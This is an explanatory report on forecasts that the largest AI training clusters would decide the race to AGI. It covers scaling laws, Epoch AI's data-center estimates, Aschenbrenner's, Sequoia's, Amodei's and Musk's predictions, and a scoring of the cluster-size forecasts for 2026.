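# Forecasts that the largest training clusters would decide the race to AGI

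## Computing power, training clusters and what it means to lead

In 2024 and 2025, several prominent writers and company leaders forecast that AI training clusters would grow toward a cost of a trillion dollars, that nations would mobilize to build them, and that whoever had the most computing power would be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can train one model together, usually at one site. The forecasts rest on the fact that, for about a decade, developers who gave their models more computing power, or "compute", mostly got better models. How far this pattern supports a claim about who will win depends on which compute one counts and how one defines winning.

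### How developers train a model, and what more compute buys

Current AI models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and training means adjusting the weights until the network does its task well.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the network predicts missing or upcoming pieces of a very large body of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, such as answers to mathematics problems. Answering users after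 training also takes compute (this is called inference), and "reasoning" models use much more of it because they work through intermediate steps before they answer.

The regularity about compute has a mathematical form for pre-training. The loss is a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that the loss follows precise power laws in the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute budget. In the notation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the scaling law for compute is

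L(C) = L∞ + A / C^α

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute gets under, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponent α is small. Suppose it is 0.05. Ten times the compute then shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase shrinks what remains by 11 percent again. Each order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten, buys a roughly steady gain and costs ten times as much as the one before.

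Buyers care more about what a model can do than about its loss. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) extends the relation between compute and loss to scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, by using the odds of a right answer. On that view, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by a constant. If the constant were two, a model that got 50 percent right would get 67 percent after one tenfold increase, 80 percent after two and 89 percent after three.

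A developer's advantage from compute therefore depends on the logarithm of the ratio between its compute and its rival's. A developer with twice its rival's compute is 0.3 orders of magnitude ahead and should expect only about a third of the gain from a tenfold lead, if other things are equal, which is a strong assumption. The law is also an unproven fit to data. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local model whose slope can differ from one experimental regime to another. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that it has held over many orders of magnitude, but that some of the theories meant to explain it rest on models far simpler than a language model.

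These laws concern pre-training, and developers now get much of their improvement elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, and Google DeepMind's policy writers illustrated this in a joint article by comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o with its o1, which was probably GPT-4o with further training in reasoning. That training likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, yet o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from inference, since o1 also uses more compute on each answer. Total training compute therefore predicts capability less well than it once did.

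### Chips, power and dollars

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Total FLOP measures the computation a training run uses, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or cluster.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 with a release price of $34,000, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. One H100e is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database sets this at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). To include cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI usually multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and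 1.4 for others.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1,019,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and 824 MW of IT power as of November 1, 2026.

| Start from | Multiply by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,019,000 H100e | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second |
| 824 MW of IT power | 1.4 for cooling and other overheads | about 1,150 MW for the whole facility |
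| 824 MW of IT power | $38 billion per GW | about $31 billion to build and equip |
| 824 MW of IT power | $8.5 million per MW per year | about $7 billion a year to own and run |

The yearly rate in the last row comes from Epoch AI's model of a typical large American site, so it is less precise than the other figures. All the estimates are uncertain, and Epoch AI expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The physical chip counts are lower than the H100e counts because newer chips are faster than the H100. For example, Epoch AI assumes that one Abilene building holds about 50,000 chips and rates it at 127,000 H100e.

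The cost per gigawatt depends on which measure of power is used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a typical cost of $44 billion per GW of server power, or about $30 billion per GW of facility power. The current figure is $38 billion per GW of IT power. Almost all of the difference between $44 billion and $38 billion comes from the change of denominator, because IT power is about 1.14 times server power, and 44 divided by 1.14 is a little under 39. At $38 billion per GW, a trillion dollars would buy about 26 GW of IT power.

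A training run can cost far less than the cluster it runs on. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars by dividing the total by what a chip actually achieves in an hour and multiplying by the hourly rent. For pre-training they assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of peak speed and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At a quarter of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic (half its 8-bit peak), a run of that size needs about 560 million chip-hours. That is $1.1 billion at $2 an hour, and $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion across the assumed ranges. The cost would be higher if much of the run were reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently. A site the size of Abilene could finish the run in a little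 over three weeks, so a "billion-dollar run" can take place on a "thirty-billion-dollar cluster".

### Four quantities of compute

The forecasts most often describe the largest single cluster, but public data track sites. Epoch AI counts as one data center any group of AI buildings near each other, usually within 10 km, that share a hardware owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. A site's total is therefore an upper limit on the size of the cluster inside it. A developer might also train one model across several sites, though Epoch AI expected in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that single-site training would remain the norm through about 2027. Which site is largest currently depends on the measure, since Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the most compute.

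**The compute fleet** is all the AI chips a developer can use for research, training and serving users. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. The AI labs of Google and Meta get only part of what their parent companies own. A ranking of chip owners therefore doesn't reliably show which lab has the most compute. Serving customers also takes up much of a fleet, and in 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and development.

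**The compute of one training run** does not necessarily grow with either of these, because a developer may use a bigger site for more runs instead of a larger one. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already complete 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month.

**The share of compute spent on research** is the least visible of the four, and possibly the most important for a race. Before the run that produces a named model, a company pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently,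 so the shares of FLOP may differ.

If most of the cost is finding out what works, a follower can skip much of it by learning from the leader. Followers should then spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai does not really, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

A company's training runs can shrink while its spending on compute grows. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, in a period when the company's spending on research and development compute nearly doubled.

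### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress means that better methods and data let a model reach the same capability with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by fitting a scaling law with a time trend to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

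Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a new method needs a quarter of the old compute for the same result, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new method counts as 4 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, the gain is about 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, a little more than one order of magnitude (OOM).

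That multiplication treats the two factors as independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling. Both help more at larger scale. If this is right, a developer with few chips gains less from the same idea than a developer with many, and some of what is counted as algorithmic progress is due to growth in compute. The eight-month figure also leaves out post-training, so it probably understates how much methods have improved since reasoning models arrived.

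### What "leading" can mean

Most rankings compare the best public models. Even this takes some statistics, because benchmarks become too easy within months or years and few models have taken all the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, where a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method. It assumes that a single number can represent a model's ability, which Epoch acknowledges is not true. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The model that leads the index may therefore not be the best at a particular task.

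A developer can lead for months without its lead showing in public rankings, because it may not have released its best models. In July 2025 an experimental, unreleased OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know little about systems that companies deploy only internally.

A lead in months, or capability lag, is the time a developer takes to match a level that a rival reached first. One way to estimate it is to divide the gap in scores by the frontier's rate of improvement. Ho and colleagues found the frontier rising by 0.55 units a year in late 2025 and the top ten models within about 0.2 units of each other, a spread equal to a little over four months of progress. The other way is to find when the leader passed the follower's current level. By that method, Epoch AI's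 *Data Insights* placed GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) in cybersecurity skills, six to seven months behind the closed models in October 2026. A six-month lead represents a larger gap in ability when the frontier is advancing faster.

The forecasts about AGI depend on a lead too large to close. A lead of a few months could become that large if the leader's models sped up its research so much that rivals could not keep up. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps rivals catch up. It is cheap and spreads capabilities even from closed models, but it cannot by itself move a follower past the frontier.

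As of December 2026, the main American developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which was called xAI when it trained Grok 4. The strongest models open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the main models in the November tests in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The main Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, which release many of their best models as open weights.

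## What the forecasts said

The fullest statement of the forecasts is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI had fired him that April, and he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays. He therefore stood to profit if others adopted his view. He showed the arithmetic behind his numbers, so readers can check most of them.

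### Ten times more compute every two years

Aschenbrenner started from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022. Public estimates put its cluster at about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which he counted as 10,000 H100 equivalents. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he projected that the largest training cluster would grow by half an order of magnitude a year, the long-run growth rate of training compute. At that rate, it would slightly more than triple each year and grow tenfold every two years.

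| Year | Chips (H100e) | Cost of the cluster | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20 percent of US electricity production |

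All of these are rough estimates, and the cost column is the roughest. Aschenbrenner counted the cost of building a cluster, whereas the often-quoted figure of $100 million for GPT-4 covers only a few months' rent of the chips. He argued that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months.

To get the $500 million for GPT-4's cluster, he assumed that each H100 cost $25,000 and that chips made up half the total cost. At the resulting $50,000 per H100, 100 million H100e would cost $5 trillion. He lowered this to about $1 trillion by assuming that the compute a dollar buys grows by about 35 percent a year. Six years of that growth after 2024 brings the cost down to about $830 billion, but he expected the need to build new power plants to raise it again. He also thought a trillion dollars might buy three times as much compute as the table shows.

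He allowed 1 kilowatt per H100e, including cooling and networking, so his gigawatt figures cover the whole facility, not just its IT power. A cluster could reach his figure for chips, cost or power without reaching the other two. At Epoch AI's current price per gigawatt, a trillion-dollar cluster would draw roughly a third of the 100 GW in his last row.

The dates are also less firm than the table suggests. The table lists a cluster with 100 times the compute of GPT-4's cluster for 2026, but in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner called one very likely by the end of 2027. He called a cluster with closer to 1,000 times the compute, costing over $100 billion, only plausible by then.

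Aschenbrenner's forecast for the largest cluster was part of a bigger forecast about spending. He expected worldwide investment in AI to double every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2028, passing $1 trillion a year by 2027. He expected revenue to justify this spending. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate had doubled in about six months, to $2 billion in February 2024, and he thought a company like Google or Microsoft might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by about 2026. As a precedent, he cited British railways, which attracted investment worth about 40 percent of a year's GDP between 1841 and 1850.

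He thought power would be the hardest thing to find. A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, compared with total US electricity production of about 4,250. He proposed using natural gas. About 1,200 new wells could supply the cluster, 40 rigs could drill them in under a year, and the power plants would cost about $100 billion. He saw permitting law and the climate commitments of governments and technology companies as the obstacles. He noted that developers could also spread a training run across many sites so that no single place had to supply all the power.

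### Why the largest cluster might not decide the race

Aschenbrenner's case for AGI rested on effective compute, in which cluster size is only one factor. He expected algorithmic progress to add another half an order of magnitude a year, as much as the growth in hardware. Together, he estimated, the two would increase effective compute by 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, to the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, or 100,000-fold. That was about the size of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student.

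Aschenbrenner then added gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step or using a computer. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", defining AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He also wrote that the error bars were large and that progress could stall if developers ran out of training data.

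Several of Aschenbrenner's qualifications weaken the idea that the largest cluster wins. He thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, would be enough for AGI. Developers would use the trillion-dollar cluster for superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, or for AGI if it proved harder than expected. Someone could therefore reach AGI before the trillion-dollar cluster existed. His AGI forecast could hold even if that cluster were never built, and building it wouldn't show who would reach AGI first.

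In his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner wrote that algorithmic advances probably contribute at least half of AI progress. He thought the algorithmic lead of Western labs might within a few years be equivalent to having a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. If that can happen between countries, it can happen between companies, and a developer with a tenth of its rival's chips could catch up by using better methods. Labs had stopped publishing their best ideas, so he expected their approaches to diverge. He thought a leading lab could get stuck for lack of data while another solved the problem and pulled ahead.

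He described a two-step path for China, which would "outbuild" the US and steal the algorithms. He argued that power and construction would limit the largest clusters more than chips would, because Huawei's chips were only about two to three times worse than Nvidia's per dollar and chips were only part of a cluster's cost. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the entire US has. He thought security at American labs was so weak that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. If both steps succeeded, the two countries would have the same methods, and the one with more compute would have the better models. Only in this scenario do the essays come close to saying that the country with the most compute would win, and the scenario depends on the theft.

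Aschenbrenner cared so much about a lead because he thought that after AGI, millions of automated researchers might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. A gap of months could then separate roughly human-level systems from much stronger ones. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological advantage of the US-led coalition over Iraq in the Gulf War. He wrote that a two-year lead would leave time to slow down for safety, but a two-month lead would not.

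To warn readers not to dismiss China, he recalled that OpenAI had looked far ahead of Google when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but that Google was a serious competitor again a year and a half later. He therefore accepted that a determined company could close a large gap that quickly without automated research, so his forecast of a lasting lead depends on research being automated.

### A government project by 2027 or 2028

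Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter, *IV. The Project*, to his prediction of national mobilization. He expected some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and elsewhere in the chapter gave the date as "late 26/27/28". He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He presented this as what would happen, whatever anyone thought of it.

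He thought outright nationalization was possible, but that the labs would more likely deal with the Defense Department as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, perhaps through a joint venture with cloud companies. Allowing for these different forms makes the forecast harder to score, because governments already buy AI services from these companies. The merger, the public money and government leadership of the work would be real changes.

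He also expected little to happen until late. His precedents were the COVID-19 pandemic, when Congress went from inaction to spending trillions within weeks, and the atomic bomb, when more than two years passed between Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt and a full-scale effort. He thought the mood in Washington would turn somber "around 26/27 or so". A quiet 2028 would therefore be strong evidence against his forecast, and a quiet 2026 only weak evidence.

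Others recommended such a project without forecasting it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the US might organize one, took up the idea and credited Aschenbrenner with bringing it into the mainstream. The report also says Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated the American labs already, and warns that a national project would not be easy to set up or secure.

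### Rival companies, or rival countries

Other forecasters agreed that compute would matter more and more, but disagreed about who was competing. *Steel, Servers and Power*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital in the summer of 2024, argued that the race was between companies. It opens by claiming that the race for model parity was over and that physical construction would shape the next phase more than scientific discovery. It predicted that the next generation of models would need about 300,000 chips, too many for any existing building. Developers would have to add 18 to 24 months of construction to the 6 to 12 months of training, so the company that built fastest would gain the most.

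Sequoia named five contenders: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. It wrote that construction efficiency "may" matter more than research breakthroughs. It left open whether the larger models would earn back their cost, and expected to find out between late 2025 and early 2026. Of the 2024 texts, Sequoia's comes closest to a claim that the best builder will have the best model, though Sequoia did not say how far ahead that builder would get.

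In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in response to the release of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that seemed to match American models at a much lower price. He forecast that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that several American companies would "definitely" have that many chips. He was unsure whether any Chinese company would, and he thought American export controls on chips would determine whether one did.

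Amodei predicted that the US and China would both have powerful AI if China got the chips. Otherwise, he expected the US and its allies to lead at least for a time, and thought that lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI. He did not predict which American company would be first, because he expected all the main ones to have the resources to build powerful AI.

His explanation of R1 is also a forecast. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, and any company with a strong pre-trained model could afford that. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end rapidly as spending on this stage grew to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what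 the big American companies had. He expected export controls to widen that gap greatly with the next generation of clusters, a view that can be tested by whether Chinese models then fell behind.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company that has more compute than its rivals and uses its own AI to speed up its research. Its Chinese competitor has much less compute but stays close, partly by stealing the American company's model, and the Chinese state helps it pool the country's resources. The American lead lasts only months, and the central question of the story is whether that leaves any room for caution.

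By May 2026 Anthropic had turned Amodei's argument into a forecast with numbers. *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, the US tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese labs from distilling American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. In the other, the US does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. *2028* put the American lead at the time it was written at several months at least. Anthropic has a commercial interest as well as a strategic one in its own and Amodei's recommendations, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

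Anthropic cited an analysis that Huawei would make only 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, but thought Chinese labs could still stay within a few months of the frontier through smuggled chips, data centers abroad and distillation. This considerably weakens the claim that compute would decide the race, because a large gap in chip production might then produce only a small gap in models unless governments closed those routes.

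Aschenbrenner thought power and construction would limit the largest clusters, which favors China, while Anthropic thinks chips will, which favors the US. They also disagree about where algorithmic progress comes from. Aschenbrenner treated it as an input separate from compute, one that a rival could steal and whose essentials a person could explain in an hour's call. Anthropic argues that labs find better methods by running experiments, so more compute yields more algorithmic progress and the advantage compounds. If Anthropic is right, a developer with few chips should fall behind faster than its chip count alone would suggest, whereas Aschenbrenner's view implies that it can stay close as long as it can get leaked ideas.

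Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI and its Colossus 2 site, made the riskiest forecast of the group. In July 2026 he conceded that Anthropic was ahead and that he "was clearly wrong" (Zimmermann 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). On September 24 he wrote that he was cautiously optimistic about having a model at the level of Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's GPT-6 within two or three months. He forecast that SpaceX would take the lead in about six months if its "second derivative" stayed strong, meaning if its rate of improvement kept rising. Forbes Italia's *Musk sfida OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) compared this with his record, which includes repeated forecasts of driverless Teslas and a 2011 forecast of people on Mars within a decade.

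The first part is due by late December 2026 and the second around the end of March 2027. When someone objected that Anthropic and OpenAI would have better models by then, Musk replied that SpaceX would keep accelerating and that its AI work was only three years old, compared with six for Anthropic and ten for OpenAI. He wrote that he was confident because bringing huge amounts of compute online quickly is extremely hard and SpaceX had proved very good at it. 凤凰网's *马斯克：若保持强劲加速度，SpaceXAI约6个月后就能领跑* (2026), a Chinese account of the posts, also reports him saying that intelligence far beyond what a task requires is pointless, like putting a brain of Newton's caliber in a toaster. If so, taking the lead would matter less for many uses than his forecast implies.

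### Who doubted it

In 2024 most of the doubt was about scale, and Aschenbrenner recorded some of it himself. Financial analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to grow by only 10 to 20 percent in 2025, to perhaps $120 billion or $130 billion, while he expected it to pass $200 billion. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, planned for AI demand to grow by 50 percent a year, which he considered far too slow. American electric utilities had raised their five-year forecast of demand growth, but only from 2.6 to 4.7 percent. These doubters had money at stake, and their forecasts can be checked as easily as his.

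Kannegieter (2024) argued in the legal and security publication *Lawfare*, two months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, that his claim that AGI was imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The step from effective compute to ability is the most open to question. Aschenbrenner's "orders of magnitude" measure effective compute, which is an input, and he describes the resulting ability by comparing models with preschoolers and high-school students. Even if the trend lines continued exactly as he drew them, another 100,000-fold increase might not produce a system that can do a researcher's job.

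In January 2025 the doubt shifted to whether compute was decisive at all. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent after DeepSeek released R1, which suggests that investors expected developers to need fewer chips. Amodei answered that the cost of reaching a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year and that developers had always spent the savings on better models, so a cheap model from a Chinese company was roughly on trend. His argument explains why spending would keep rising, but it is weaker evidence that the biggest spender would stay ahead, since the same fall in costs helps poorer rivals match last year's best models.

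### Five claims to score

None of these forecasters claimed that having the most chips guarantees having the best model. Their forecasts become that stronger claim when people leave out the qualifications, and it needs testing because so much policy and investment depends on it. Separating the forecasts about cluster size from those about its consequences also helps, because the evidence for each is different and some of the forecast dates have not arrived.

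A factor of three is a natural margin for cluster size because clusters grow by about that much each year on Aschenbrenner's trend. The chip, cost and power forecasts for 2026 each get their own score, and the rows for 2028 and 2030 remain open.

The ranking of models is informative only when developers' compute differs greatly, since similar performance from two developers whose compute differs by a factor of two would fit almost any theory. Time lags also matter, because by Sequoia's figures a developer that starts building today gets its model two to three years later. A developer may therefore have several times its rival's chips for a while before it has a model trained on them.

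"Far less compute" means a tenth or less of the leader's. On Aschenbrenner's trend, compute grows tenfold in two years. Aschenbrenner expected rising costs to leave only two or three leading players, with open models surviving a couple of years behind. A developer that keeps up through distillation still counts against this forecast, which was only about who would remain in contention.

A lead of a year or more counts as large. A year is the lower end of Anthropic's range and lies between the two months that Aschenbrenner feared and the two years he hoped for. The claim about a lasting lead applies to both companies and countries, and it could be true of one but not the other.

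| Claim | When it falls due | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cluster size and cost | End of 2026, then 2028 and 2030 | In 2026 the largest site has about 1 million H100e, draws about 1 GW and costs tens of billions of dollars | It reaches less than a third of those figures, more than a year behind the trend |
| 2. National mobilization | End of 2028 | A government merges or directs the leading developers' AGI work and pays for much of it, even if only through contracts | Developers still compete, raise their own money and run their own research, while governments test, license, buy and restrict exports |
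| 3. Compute rank sets model rank | Testable now | Developers with several times a rival's compute nearly always have the better model, after allowing time to build and train | Developers often beat rivals that have several times their compute |
| 4. Developers with far less compute fall out of contention | Testable now | No developer with a tenth or less of the leader's compute stays within a year of the frontier | At least one does so through several generations of models |
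| 5. The leader gains a lasting lead | 2028 | One developer, or one country, is a year or more ahead and the gap is growing | The lead changes hands, or the gap stays at a few months |

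## How large and how costly the clusters became

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was fairly close. He expected the largest cluster to have about 1 million H100e, draw about 1 GW and cost tens of billions of dollars. By the start of December 2026, the largest site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.5 million H100e, could draw about 1.7 GW including cooling, and had cost roughly $47 billion. His forecast for 2028 looks less accurate. He predicted a 10 GW cluster, but the largest site now expected that year would draw about 2.7 GW.

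### Measuring a data center from outside

Companies rarely publish the size of their data centers, so most of these figures are estimates by Epoch AI. Its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. They tell an AI data center from a warehouse by its backup generators, electrical substation and the cooling equipment around the buildings or on the roofs.

The cooling equipment is the most useful clue, because almost all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Epoch's researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and its fans. For a whole site they then calculate

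IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. A Google building in Omaha, for example, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model gives a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

When the researchers know which chips a site holds, they multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip and add 14 percent for other equipment. They trust this method more, but companies rarely disclose enough to use it. Permits for backup diesel generators provide another check, but a weaker one at the largest sites, where companies increasingly install less backup than peak demand. For Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, including cooling, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

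Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's prediction was between 77 and 118 percent of it. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because they had tuned it on the same cases. Their usual margin, a factor of 1.4 either way, is wider and puts Colossus 2 between about 890 and 1,740 MW. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger errors. The model for cooling towers once gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, and the researchers later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers.

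Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is harder to measure because its buildings have no external cooling equipment to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies instead on permits, a statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 chips were running there in October 2025, and a rule of thumb that a building opens about five months after its roof is finished.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The database could therefore be missing a site larger than any it lists, although the cooling equipment for a gigawatt site is hard to hide.

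### The forecast for 2026

Aschenbrenner's power figures include cooling, so the fair comparison is with the power of the whole facility.

| | Chips (H100e) | IT power | Whole facility | Cost to build and equip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2026 | 1 million | | 1 GW | tens of billions of dollars |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | about 1,700 MW | about $47 billion |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | about 1,240 MW | $39.3 billion |
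| Abilene (Oracle) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | about 1,150 MW | $31.2 billion |

All three sites exceed 1 GW when cooling is included, and two exceed 1 million H100 equivalents. The $47 billion for Colossus 2, in Memphis, is its IT power multiplied by the usual $38 billion per GW. New Carlisle had more IT power until recently. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from early November, ranked Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. Epoch AI has since raised that figure to 1,246 MW, which puts Colossus 2 first in both power and compute.

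Statements by the companies support much of this. Epoch AI cites an Oracle executive who told investors in September that six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW, had been handed over to the customer. The figure for the last two buildings is an estimate from satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a SpaceX securities filing supports about 946 MW and 1.1 million H100e at the Memphis site by June 2026. The forecast would be correct on that lower figure too.

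The forecast also holds up along the way. Comparing Aschenbrenner's trend line with the record holders tracked by Epoch AI, updated for 2026, gives this:

| Date | Largest site by compute | Estimate (H100e) | Aschenbrenner's trend (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 105,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 180,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 270,000 |
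| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 480,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 640,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 | 830,000 |
| December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,400,000 |

The first row barely tests his forecast, because he published it three months before that date, but the later rows are real predictions. Agreement this close is partly luck, because each estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 and his starting point was rough. But his growth rate was also close. He assumed about 3.2-fold a year, and the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year.

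A more cautious extrapolation was less accurate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading system's power was doubling each year and its hardware cost was growing 1.9-fold. Starting from Colossus 1's 300 MW and $7 billion in March 2025, those rates give about 950 MW and $20 billion of hardware in late 2026, and Colossus 2 is well past both figures.

Aschenbrenner slightly underestimated prices. His assumptions imply about $27,000 per H100e in 2026, while the estimates are a little over $30,000 for Colossus 2 and Abilene and about $48,000 for New Carlisle. The site estimates come from Epoch's cost model rather than from invoices. The model uses the same cost per watt at every site, so New Carlisle looks expensive only because Amazon's own chips do less computation per watt.

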